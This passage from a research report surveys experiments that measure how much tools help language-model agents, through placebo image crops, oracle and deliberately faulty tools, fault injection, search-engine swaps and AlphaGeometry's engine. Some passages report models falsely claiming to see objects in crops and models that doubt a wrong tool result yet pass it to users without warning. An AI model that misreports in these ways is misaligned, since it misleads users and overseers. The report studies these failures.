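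DeepEyes lost nothing, apparently because its answers depend little on what its crops show. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the model's first crop with a random one that did not contain the object in question, and DeepEyes still claimed to see the object 98.8% of the time. PixelReasoner did so 56.9% of the time. CodeV made the opposite mistake, denying that it saw the object in 87.9% of crops that did contain it. An earlier study, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), likewise found that altering the crops changed the answers of DeepEyes and PixelReasoner much less than altering their written reasoning did.

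A placebo therefore lowers the performance of a model that reads its tool's output, but not of one that ignores it. A large "routine cost" may be a sign that the model is attending to the output, and a routine cost of zero may mean that it calls the tool without using the results.

A placebo comparison also requires the model to call the tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that looked ideal for testing a retrieval tool, but an agent finished it in 41 turns without calling the tool. When the agent never calls the tool, the real and placebo conditions are identical, so including such a task pulls the measured value of the output towards zero.

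### The choice of placebo changes the answer

An empty reply, a black image and a random image are useless in different ways. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such placebos on 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. The comparison used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much stronger than the models in the calculator study. GPT-5.4 scored 14.33% without a tool and 31.22% with real crops, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.33% and 56.00%. The table shows the routine cost and output value that each placebo implies.

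| What the tool returned | GPT-5.4: routine | GPT-5.4: output | Gemini 3.1 Pro: routine | Gemini 3.1 Pro: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | −6.00 | +22.89 | −4.33 | +44.00 |
| Blurred crop | −3.00 | +19.89 | −2.33 | +42.00 |
| Mosaic | −1.66 | +18.55 | +1.00 | +38.67 |
| Random crop | +9.34 | +7.55 | +9.34 | +30.33 |
| Random crop without the target | −4.00 | +20.89 | −3.00 | +42.67 |

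Unlike the other four placebos, the random crop made both models better than they were with no tool, because a random piece of the picture sometimes contains the answer. The advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues excluded the target. A placebo should match the real output in size and form but should not contain the information whose value the experiment is measuring. The other four placebos agree fairly well, and their small routine costs could be partly noise, since each placebo score is a proportion of 300 questions.

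The two tasks differ in how much accuracy the model could lose, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the calculator study. Qwen3-4B solved 85% of the word problems unaided, so it could lose up to 85 points and gain at most 15. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16% of the picture questions unaided, so it could lose at most 16 points. Neither experiment gives a general estimate of how much accuracy models lose by calling a tool.

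Even a black image can mislead a model. On HR-Bench, another test with high-resolution pictures, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 47.50% from the question alone. It scored 38.50% when it had the full picture but every crop came back black. Kimi K2.5 and a large Qwen3-VL model showed the same pattern. The black crops apparently lowered accuracy more than the full picture raised it.

### Swapping one reply and freezing the rest

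Much of this harm arises because the model reacts to a bad reply with more calls. Wang and colleagues avoid that by intervening at a single step. They freeze the transcript just after the model has requested a crop, attach either the real crop or one from elsewhere in the image, and read off at once how probable the model finds each answer option. Their yardstick is the gap between the probability of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong one, which runs from −1 to 1. The gain from a call is the gap after it minus the gap before it, and

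value of the reply = gain with the real crop − gain with the substitute.

The real-crop and substitute versions contain the same request, so subtracting one gain from the other removes the effect of having asked. Averaged over all calls on V\*, DeepEyes gained 0.412 with real crops and 0.359 with substitutes, so the crop's content accounts for 0.053. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 0.200 with real crops and 0.001 with substitutes, so nearly all of its gain came from the content. In DeepEyes, zooming itself seems to raise confidence in an answer the model already favoured.

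A low value can mean that the crop had little left to add, rather than that the model ignored it. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the gap already exceeded 0.95 before the crop arrived. Among the remaining calls, the average value was 0.55. But the method measures what the model would answer immediately, so it misses the value of a crop that helps by showing the model where to look next.

### When the routine helps

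The calling routine can help a model as well as hurt it, so its effect is not always a cost. Anthropic's "think" tool, for example, fetches nothing and changes nothing, and only gives the model a place to write down a thought mid-task. In effect it is a placebo given openly. On τ-bench, a test in which the model acts as a customer service agent, adding the tool raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.783 to 0.812 on retail tasks. On airline tasks the score rose from 0.370 to 0.570, but that arm also had a prompt with worked examples of how to reason, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the tool. Anthropic now recommends the model's built-in extended thinking instead in most cases.

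On other tasks, the routine of using a tool does not help without the output. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested models on long symbolic calculations, first with code execution and then with execution switched off but the earlier conversation kept. With execution off, accuracy on the next step stayed between 0 and 0.4% even with extra attempts, no better than guessing among 220 options.

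### The order of the steps

The staged chain introduces the calling routine before the information. An experimenter could reverse that order by having the harness work out the sums in advance and paste them into the plain prompt, so that the model gets the information without making a call. Qwen3-4B scores 85.44% with the plain prompt, so it could gain at most 14.56 points this way. In the staged chain, the measured gain from the calculator's output is 21.44 points, more than the output could add to the same model's plain reasoning. The gap is larger for Qwen3-32B, which gained 24.84 points from the output in the staged chain but could gain at most 8.60 over the plain prompt.

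The two orders differ because the routine and the information interact, as in the four-cell table at the start. A calculator's answer helps a model more if the model has stopped doing its own arithmetic. A full account needs the missing cell. Zhao and colleagues run something close to it when they choose training questions. They give the model the right crop directly and check whether its answers improve over the whole image alone. This comparison does not depend on whether the model knows where to zoom.

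### The dispute over a description without a tool

One more baseline looks attractive because it holds the prompt nearly constant. The experimenter shows the model the tool's description but forbids its use, so that the tool-on and tool-off arms read almost the same text. Ma and colleagues, whose crop-tool study supplied the four-way breakdown of changed answers, tried this and rejected it. Before their training, the two models averaged the following over six benchmarks:

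| Model | No tool | Description only | Tool available | Gain over no tool | Gain over description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48.4% | 42.6% | 42.2% | −6.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 53.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% | +8.2 | +21.2 |

Describing a tool that the model was forbidden to use lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score by 5.8 points and Qwen3-VL's by 13.0 points. On V\* alone, Qwen3-VL's score fell by 25.6 points. Ma and colleagues argue that using these lowered scores as a baseline would "overstate tool gains", because part of the measured gain would be recovery from the experimenter's restriction.

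The paper's other data also suggest that the 13-point loss comes mostly from the ban and not from the description. When Qwen3-VL was free to call the tool, only about 1% of tasks went from right to wrong without a call. This evidence is imperfect, because a free model probably skips the tool on the tasks where it needs it least. But it makes sense that the ban hurt Qwen3-VL more, since its maker had trained it to use this tool.

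The same choice of baseline matters in the calculator study, where the formatted prompt plays a similar part. Qwen3-32B scored 15.64 points lower with the calculator than with plain reasoning, but only 2.80 points lower than with the formatted prompt, because the format alone had already caused most of the drop. Zhang and colleagues report the whole chain of comparisons, and the best reason to run one is that it shows both figures.

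Each baseline suits a different question:

| The working tool compared with | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No tool and no mention of one | Should this model have the tool on these tasks? |
| A description of a tool the model may not use | What happens if the service goes down and nobody edits the prompt? |
| A placebo tool | How much does the model depend on the replies once it has begun to call? |
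| The same run with one reply swapped | What did that reply add at that moment? |
| The same information, pasted into the prompt | What does it cost the model to fetch the information itself? |

A developer deciding whether to deploy Qwen3-VL with its crop tool should therefore use the gain of 8.2 points. The gain of 21.2 points is relevant only if the alternative is a prompt that lists a tool the model can't use.

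## What do a perfect tool and a faulty tool show?

A placebo removes the useful content from a tool's replies. An experimenter can also keep the content but vary its quality. An oracle tool, whose output is always correct, shows how well the model does when the tool makes no errors. A degraded tool gives deliberately faulty output to show how much the model depends on the tool being right.

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with its real search engine and 85 with an oracle that always supplies the right documents. With better search, the agent would have solved 25 more tasks, so the tool was the limit on those. The remaining 15 fail even with the right documents in the prompt, so they are limited by the model or the harness. This interpretation holds only if the oracle replaces nothing but the tool, and in practice oracles often do part of the model's job too.

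### An oracle that hands over the answer

Zhang and colleagues, whose placebo calculator cut Qwen3-4B's score by 54 points, also tested an oracle calculator. It returned the correct answer to the whole problem, whatever expression the model typed. The table compares this with plain reasoning and the ordinary tools, on the same word problems and HotpotQA questions as before.

| Task | Model | Plain reasoning | Ordinary tools | Tool returns the right answer |
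|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | 52.08% | 89.20% |
| Word problems | Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | 75.76% | 93.40% |
| Word problems | GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | 76.60% | 82.24% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 74.79% | 72.32% | 93.05% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 84.15% | 83.03% | 90.70% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06% | 86.44% | 91.71% |

Qwen3-4B gains 37 points on the word problems with the oracle, but the calculator did not hold it back. An ordinary calculator already returns the exact result of any valid expression. Qwen3-4B lost those points by typing the wrong expression or by stopping after one call when the problem needed several. The oracle removed the need to write correct expressions or make several calls, so it replaced the model's work rather than the calculator's.

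An oracle that returns the final answer tests whether the model will accept an answer, not whether it can compute one. GPT-4.1-mini got almost 18% of the word problems wrong even when the oracle gave it the answer, and scored 8 points lower than when it reasoned without any tool.

Zhang and colleagues call it an integration failure when the last tool output is correct and the model's final answer is not. With the ordinary calculator, only 11 of Qwen3-4B's 1,198 wrong answers were integration failures. With the oracle, integration failures made up 65.6% of its errors, or about 177 cases. For Qwen3-32B, the count rose from 17 to about 122. GPT-4.1-mini already had 93 with the ordinary calculator, which fits its small gain from the oracle.

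The oracle itself may cause some of these failures. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 5 pencils. A careful model first enters 3 × 12, which should give 36, but the oracle returns 31, the answer to the whole problem. The model may then subtract 5 and answer 26, or conclude that the calculator is broken. Either response would be sensible. A fairer oracle would return the correct result for the step the model is attempting, though the experimenter would then have to work out which step that is.

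The same study included an input oracle, which removed the distracting sentences from the problem and left the calculator unchanged. On the word problems, it changed the scores of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini by +0.40, +3.96 and −0.60 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that computation limits these agents more than distracting text does. That may well be true, but comparing the gains from the two oracles can't establish it. The other oracle supplies the answer, so it would probably produce the larger gain whatever the real bottleneck was.

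### Oracles that stop short of the answer

*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by withholding the answer. Its benchmark has 405 investigations of real disasters, such as the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest. For each one, the agent typically gets 34 files of station records, satellite data and agency reports. It has to find the relevant ones (about seven sources per task), do fairly simple calculations and explain what happened. The main score, from 0 to 100, averages one grade for the answer and one for the research process.

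They then removed one obstacle at a time and reran the same tasks:

| Help given to the agent | Score | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.39 | | |
| The list of relevant files | 81.11 | +14.72 | +5.48 to +24.69 |
| A map of the role each piece of evidence plays | 77.73 | +11.34 | +2.34 to +21.25 |
| The useful kinds of tool | 68.58 | +2.19 | −3.55 to +7.28 |
| A high-level plan | 65.84 | −0.54 | −7.07 to +4.35 |

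Only the two kinds of help with evidence made a difference that chance can't easily explain. Cui and colleagues conclude that finding the right observations is the clearest bottleneck. On questions about how an event unfolded in space and time, the list of files raised the score from 64.40 to 91.47.

This experiment is better than giving the agent the answer, because the agent still has to do everything that follows the search. But it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the tool's. The agent normally finds files by choosing what to look for and then running a search tool, and the list of files replaces both steps. The gain of 14.72 is therefore roughly what better file-finding could add, whether from a better model or a better search tool.

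The small effects also need careful interpretation. The baseline agent already had a router that picked 20 tools for it, so the list of useful tools could add little. A plan may fail to help because the agent already plans well, because it doesn't follow the plan or because the plan is too general. The intervals are also wide enough to include a gain of 4 points from the plan or 7 from the tool list.

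The relevant-file oracle helps because it selects the relevant files. Supplying more information isn't enough by itself. In another experiment in the same study, GPT-5.5 scored 73.80 at high reasoning effort when it could open files and run calculations, but 8.90 when it received the text in its prompt and had no tools.

### Changing the search engine under a fixed model

Oracles are an extreme case, since no real tool is perfect. A more practical experiment keeps the model the same and replaces one real tool with a better one. Search engines are a natural choice, but live web search is hard to control because pages change between runs and search companies don't reveal how their engines work.

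In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) solved this by using a fixed set of documents. They started from the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, and had OpenAI's o3 propose web pages that supported each known answer. Student annotators spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and kept 830 questions. Adding misleading pages from ordinary web searches brought the collection to 100,195 documents. Any engine can search this collection, so a difference between two engines can't come from one having better pages.

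The study compared BM25, which matches the words in a query to the words in a document, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that matches by meaning. It also tested two models with all the verified evidence in the prompt.

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% |
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | not reported |

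The better engine more than doubled GPT-4.1's score. Nothing else changed, so the 20.84-point gain is the effect of the engine on this model. The oracle adds another 58 points. GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4.1 with the same engine and documents, so the engine alone doesn't explain those 58 points.

The difference comes largely from how the models searched. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and retrieved 79% of the evidence documents, while GPT-4.1 made about 9 and retrieved 37%. Qwen3-32B retrieved 8% and averaged fewer than one search per question, even though the prompt told it to use the tool. The oracle replaces both the search engine and the model's role in using it, including writing queries and deciding when to stop.

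The oracle still helps identify which of a model's skills is weak. Qwen3-32B trailed GPT-4.1 by 25 points with the better engine and by 10 with the evidence supplied. In the latter case, it failed about 6% of the questions only because the documents were too long for it. Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-32B reads evidence nearly as well as GPT-4.1 and falls behind mainly in searching for it.

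Three features of the set-up affect how far these numbers carry over to other settings:

- **The questions.** The annotators dropped questions for which they couldn't assemble sufficient evidence. That guarantees that a perfect search would find what it needs, which isn't true of the open web, so part of the 93% is there by construction.
- **The collection.** When the researchers added millions of general web pages, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.36% to 7.11% with the neural engine and rose from 3.49% to 5.42% with BM25. The better engine's advantage shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. Its lead survived, but the size of the lead depends on what else is in the pile.
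- **The settings.** The engines returned only the beginning of each document. Adding a tool that opens whole documents raised GPT-4.1 from 35.42% to 43.61%. BM25 also has two adjustable parameters, one of which controls how strongly it penalizes long documents, and *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) searched over both to find out why BM25 does badly on this collection. A swap compares two engines as someone configured them, and a poorly configured loser makes the winner look better than it is.

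### Making a tool worse by known amounts

An experimenter can corrupt different known shares of a tool's outputs and plot the score at each share, much as pharmacologists give groups different doses of a drug and plot the response.

For a task that needs one tool call, the expected curve is a straight line. Let *a* be the model's score when the output is right, *b* its score when the output is wrong, and *d* the share of outputs that are wrong. Then

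score = (1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*,

and the score falls by *a* − *b* as *d* goes from 0 to 1. In the invented example at the start of this report, the stronger model scored 90% with a calculator and 40% without. Suppose it scores 20% when the calculator is wrong, because it sometimes copies a bad result on a problem it could have solved itself. The line then runs from 90 down to 20, and crosses the no-calculator score of 40 at *d* = 50/70, or about 71%. This model should keep the calculator unless more than 71% of its outputs are wrong.

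Tasks with several calls are more fragile. If a task needs five correct outputs in a row and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time.

Sun, Min and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Tools Fail* (2024). They generated 300 arithmetic problems with three whole numbers, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave them to five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first measured how well each model did alone. Then they added a calculator's output to the prompt, either correct or altered by replacing a digit, changing the number's magnitude or flipping its sign.

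With the broken calculator, the models' accuracy dropped well below their best scores without a tool, by as much as 47%. The models mostly copied the wrong number and sometimes invented a justification for it. The exceptions were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which coped with flipped signs. A one-line warning that the tool can make mistakes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model also reasoned step by step.

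Sun and colleagues then asked the models only to accept or reject each output, and mixed in 300 correct outputs. The models found this easier than producing the right answer, and the larger ones could reject most wrong outputs even on sums they couldn't do themselves. The correct outputs are an important control, because without them a model that rejected everything would look like a perfect detector. The smaller models moved toward rejecting everything once the prompt warned them about the tool.

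The way the dose was measured also mattered in this experiment. The models' rejections depended little on how far the wrong number was from the right one and much more on how many characters differed. Replacing 123 with −123 is a large numerical error but adds only one character, while replacing it with 119 is a small numerical error but changes two.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested the same idea on 14 newer models with errors of different sizes. The models solved arithmetic problems with a code runner, and the harness multiplied or divided each result by a known factor, sometimes reversing the sign as well. When the factor was between 1.01 and 2, the models gave the wrong number as their answer 35.5% of the time. When it was between about 2 and 101, they did so 24.5% of the time. The rate fell by only 11 points even though the errors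 were much larger, which suggests that the models often don't check the size of a result at all.

In web search results, the same researchers replaced the right answer with one of three kinds of wrong answer. The models adopted plausible alternatives, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, in 68.0% of cases. They adopted invented names and implausible values in 36.9% of cases, and unrelated answers, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, in 12.6%. The models seem to react to whether an answer is of the right type, even though an invented person is arguably as wrong as the number 11. Faults in search results therefore don't fall on a single scale from mild to severe.

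### When the dose doesn't arrive

The horizontal axis of a dose-response curve should show the faults the model received, which may be fewer than the experimenter planned. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that injected timeouts took effect in 99% of the trials that used them, but faults tied to a particular tool took effect in only 71% to 74%, even though the researchers chose tools that a correct solution would call. In the remaining trials, the agent never triggered the fault.

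Something similar can happen when the experimenter edits documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studied systems that fetch passages and place them in the model's prompt, and altered some of the passages by rule. Sometimes the rule found nothing to alter, so the results are grouped here by the number of passages actually altered. Among questions the models had answered correctly with clean passages, the share on which they were fooled was 0.4% with no altered passage, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The 0.4% figure is a check on the method and shows that the procedure itself does almost no harm. The groups contain different questions, though, and the models may be easier to fool on questions whose passages are easy to alter, so it is uncertain exactly how the share rises with the number of altered passages.

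*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) included that check from the start. The researchers placed a program between the agent and its tools that could pass everything through unchanged or inject faults. They based the mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public software projects. Average task scores fell from 8.08 out of 10 when the program changed nothing to 3.23 when it injected faults.

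In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, no fault reached the agent. Leaving these runs out increases the fall from 60% to 67%. The 60% figure measures the effect of working with unreliable tools, including the times the agent avoids them, while the 67% figure measures the effect once a fault reaches the agent. But the second comparison excludes runs based on the agent's own behavior. In 17 of the 55, the agent answered acceptably without calling any tool, so an agent that relies on its own knowledge will have more runs left out.

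The kind of fault also matters. In this mixture, 71% of the faults were explicit error messages, which test whether the agent can recover from an obvious fault. A wrong number that looks right tests whether the agent notices the fault.

### Four reasons for a flat curve

If the score barely moves as the tool gets worse, the model may be robust because it detects the faults. But it may also be able to do the task itself, it may ignore the tool, or the faults may never have reached it. Logs of what the model received show whether the faults arrived. Distinguishing the other three explanations requires tasks that the model can't solve without the tool.

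| Why the score stays flat | What happens on tasks the model fails without the tool |
|---|---|
| The model ignores the tool's output | Correct outputs don't help, and wrong ones don't change its answers |
| The model has the skill itself | Correct outputs help, and wrong ones mislead it |
| The model detects faults | Correct outputs help, and the model doubts wrong ones instead of repeating them |

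DeepEyes, the image model whose score on V\* barely changed when random crops replaced real ones, probably fails to use its crops on VisualProbe, a harder set of image questions. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 42.9% there with real crops, 44.2% with random ones and 42.9% with none. Its flat score on V\* could mean that it sees well enough not to need crops. That explanation is unlikely on VisualProbe, because DeepEyes failed more than half of the questions and another model, Mini-o3, gained 21 points from real crops.

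To check whether a model has the skill itself, the experimenter compares its answers with and without the tool. *MemToC* (2026), a test of conflicts between a model's memory and its tools, records the model's answer to every question before showing it any tool output. Yang and colleagues use answers given without the tool to calculate an override rate. They ask each question three times without the tool, keep the questions the model gets right at least twice, and count how often a wrong tool output then replaces the right answer.

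The override rate distinguishes relying on a tool out of need from relying on it out of habit. GPT-5.4-mini solved 93.1% of the arithmetic problems alone, yet it gave the corrupted answer on 49.1% of the problems it could solve. Muse Glimmer-30B solved 93.0% alone and gave the corrupted answer only 4.7% of the time. Their skill was nearly the same, so it can't explain this difference. Robustness to one faulty tool doesn't necessarily carry over to another, since Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 67.7% of the plausible wrong answers in web search.

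Four larger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, did somewhat better in search, though on only a subset of the questions. They still adopted about half of the plausible wrong answers. Their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%, compared with an average of 56.4% for the other 14 models.

*ToolGate* (2026) found a lower override rate in models that use image tools. It made the models commit to an answer just before each tool call. When the committed answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The paper treats this as a rough estimate, partly because judgments about whether a tool's output was correct often disagreed.

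A model can also detect a fault without acting on it. Yang and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found cases in which a model questioned a result, and even stated the correct value, but still gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Such a model's curve is steep even though it has the skill and detects the fault.

### Steep curves and recoveries

A steep curve shows that tool faults hurt performance, but it doesn't always show that the model needed the tool. The harness's call limit can make the curve steeper, as it did for Mini-o3, which kept requesting new crops to replace the random ones until it ran out of calls.

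The prompt can have the same effect. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 tools and 31 mathematics problems, and told them to use the tools instead of working by hand. When the tools worked, both models got every graded answer right. When the harness corrupted a single tool result, Haiku 4.5 fell to 72.4% and Sonnet 5 to 81.5%. According to the paper, the problems were easy enough to do without tools, so the drop reflects how much the models trusted the tools, not how much they needed them.

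Both models returned to 100% when they had to reconsider before submitting, but the harness corrupted only one call per problem. Of the 55 graded runs with a corrupted result, 39 continued with a different tool call, 11 repeated the identical call and 5 made no further call. The 11 repeated calls returned the true result because the fault had gone away. A calculator that stayed broken would return the same wrong number again, so some of the recovery would probably disappear.

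Reconsidering also did little harm when the tools were right. Each model wrongly challenged a correct output on 1 of 31 problems and still gave the right final answer. When checking was optional, the models often didn't do it, and accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%.

### Did the agent ignore the evidence or never see it?

The override rate works when the model could have known the answer in advance. An agent that changes a flight booking has to check whether the airline's system has saved the change. If the system reports success but hasn't saved it, and the agent tells the customer the booking has been changed, it matters whether the agent had already seen the unchanged booking.

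*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,191 runs of customer service tasks with injected faults. It defines an agent as adopting a fault when the agent treats the false information as true in a message or an action. Agents adopted the fault in 101 of the 141 runs with a false report that a booking had been saved. Most people would read this as agents ignoring the evidence 72% of the time.

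But in 57 of the 101 runs, the agent never looked at the booking again, and in another 27 it looked only after it had told the customer or acted on the false report. It saw the contradicting evidence in time in only 17 runs. In the other 84, the agent didn't check before it acted, a weakness that needs a different fix from disbelieving what it saw.

Agents also ignored visible evidence of errors. In one kind of fault, the system moved a return flight's date to before the outbound flight, and both dates appeared in the same reply. The agents adopted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

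Three human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on which runs counted as adoption, but automated judges did much worse, even when He and colleagues gave them a description of the fault. One language-model judge found 83% of the adoptions, but it also wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 runs it judged in which the agent met the fault and did not rely on it. It located the exact step at which the agent first relied on the fault in only 49% of cases. A study that relies on such a judge will overstate how often its most careful agents adopt the fault, because those agents have the most runs in which they meet the fault and do not rely on it.

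The text around the tool also affects whether an agent checks in time. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the booking, keeping the models and the fault the same, the number of runs with such a check fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

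## What can the tool do without the model?

The experiments so far keep the model and change the tool, but an experimenter can also remove the model and keep the tool. The simplest way to do this is a tool-only baseline, in which the experimenter gives each task directly to the tool and grades the output. This adds a "no model" row to the four-cell table.

Some tools can accept a task directly. A proof engine takes a theorem, and a search engine takes a question. A calculator can't do anything with a word problem until someone types an expression, so its tool-only score is zero and uninformative. To get a useful score, experimenters can give the tool a simple operator, which is a program without a language model that makes choices in the model's place. It may choose at random or follow a fixed rule, such as multiplying all the numbers in the problem.

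Suppose a script with that rule solves 35 of the 100 invented word problems. The weaker model solved 50 with the calculator and 20 without it, so the calculator adds 30 points to the model's score. The model with the calculator beats the script by only 15 points, which is what the model adds to the calculator.

### How an engine and a model share a geometry proof

The best-documented case is geometry at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that combines a deduction engine with a language model.

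The engine holds rules of the form "if these facts are true, so is this one". It applies all of them repeatedly until no new facts appear. An algebraic component adds whatever follows from the equations between angles, lengths and ratios. The engine contains no neural network and needs no guidance.

The tool can only reason about points already in the diagram, but many proofs need an extra one. For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle with AB = AC, we can add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles match. In an olympiad problem there are endless points to choose from, and most don't help.

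The language model reads the problem and proposes one construction, the harness adds the new point to the diagram, and the engine runs again. This repeats until the engine reaches the conclusion or the search reaches its limit.

The model's skill also depends on the engine. Trinh and colleagues generated random diagrams, ran the engine on them and trained the model on the resulting 100 million theorems and proofs. The engine still works when the model is removed from the finished system, but nobody could have built this model without an engine.

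### How the baseline rose

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems, a set now known as IMO-30. The table shows their results and those of two later papers.

| What chooses the extra points | Engine | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AlphaGeometry's | 14 |
| GPT-4 | AlphaGeometry's | 15 |
| Fixed rules written by people | AlphaGeometry's | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | AlphaGeometry's | 25 (later corrected to 24) |
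| Nothing | AlphaGeometry's plus Wu's method | 21 |
| Nothing | HAGeo's | 15 |
| Random choice | HAGeo's | 25 |
| HAGeo's heuristic | HAGeo's | 28 |

Trinh and colleagues credit the model with 11 problems, the difference between the 14 solved without it and the 25 solved with it. Compared with the fixed-rule baseline, the model adds only 7. They gave that baseline 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing time.

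Three months later, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined another baseline. Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates and tests whether the conclusion follows. The procedure is fixed, so it needs no operator. The AlphaGeometry paper had reported that Wu's method solved 10 problems, with up to 48 hours for each. Sinha and colleagues ran it on a laptop and solved 15 problems, including 14 within five seconds, even though they could translate only 26 of the 30 problems into the program's format.

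The engine and Wu's method together solved 21 problems, because Wu's method solved 15, including 7 that the engine could not. This cut AlphaGeometry's lead over purely symbolic methods from 7 problems to 4. Wu's method also solved 2 of the 5 problems that AlphaGeometry failed to solve.

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, December 2025) presents a system called HAGeo. The team wrote their own engine, which solved 15 problems alone. They then added random constructions to the diagram and ran the engine again, trying different constructions whenever it failed. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, this method solved 25.

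HAGeo's heuristic solved 28 problems. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. It picks at random among these promising points. The fixed rules in the AlphaGeometry paper did not use such coincidences, which may be one reason they did much worse.

Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 from the 2020 olympiad. Step 9 assumes that three points lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. This reduces AlphaGeometry's total to 24. The mistake was the tool's, because the engine wrote that step. Duan and colleagues then had an IMO gold medallist check HAGeo's own proofs by hand.

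### Did the model add nothing?

Random points did just as well as AlphaGeometry's language model, but they were used with a faster engine, so the result doesn't show that the model contributed nothing. On the same machine, HAGeo's engine averaged 1.75 seconds per problem on IMO-30, while AlphaGeometry's averaged 42.77.

HAGeo's engine also allows two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's does not. A solver can therefore prove that lines *a* and *b* cross on a circle by marking the point where *a* meets the circle, proving that this point is also on *b*, and concluding that it is the crossing point. The scores of 25 and 24 thus come from different tools as well as different operators.

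The test set is also small and fairly easy. Even if HAGeo solved every problem that AlphaGeometry did and four more, a split that lopsided would arise by chance one time in eight. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 olympiad-level problems with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7 and an average of 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-30. This table groups their results, with 2,048 attempts per problem for the random points and the heuristic.

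| Rated difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo's heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 273 | 162 | 189 | 228 |
| 4 and above | 136 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

Random points beat AlphaGeometry only on the easier problems. On the harder ones, choosing points well matters more, and the heuristic solved more than twice as many as either random points or AlphaGeometry.

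AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage here too. To fit the time limit on a 64-core machine, Duan and colleagues reduced the number of approaches it pursued at once from 512 to 16. They also stopped each engine run after 60 seconds, which probably cut off many of the slower runs. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original engine took 1,180 seconds on average on 25 olympiad problems that need extra points, while its replacement took 3.4 seconds.

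A fairer test keeps the engine the same and changes the source of the extra points. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *GenesisGeo*, a report they have since revised. They ran the engine they had built with no extra points, with points from their own version of HAGeo's heuristic, and with points from a small model they had trained. One version of the model took only text as input, and the other also took the diagram.

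| What chooses the extra points | IMO-30 | 95 IMO problems | 409-problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| Heuristic, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Trained model, text only | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Trained model, text and diagram | 29 | 63 | 278 |

On the largest set, the better model solved 175 problems that the engine could not solve alone, only 8 more than the heuristic's 167. The text-only version had no advantage over the heuristic.

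The comparison still isn't exact. Zhu and colleagues warn that the search budgets are not directly comparable, because the heuristic made a fixed number of engine calls while the model expanded a search tree. HAGeo's code is not public, so they had to rebuild the heuristic from its description. The original heuristic solved 287 of the 409 problems. They left out five problems that AlphaGeometry can't express, but solving all five would have brought their model to only 283.

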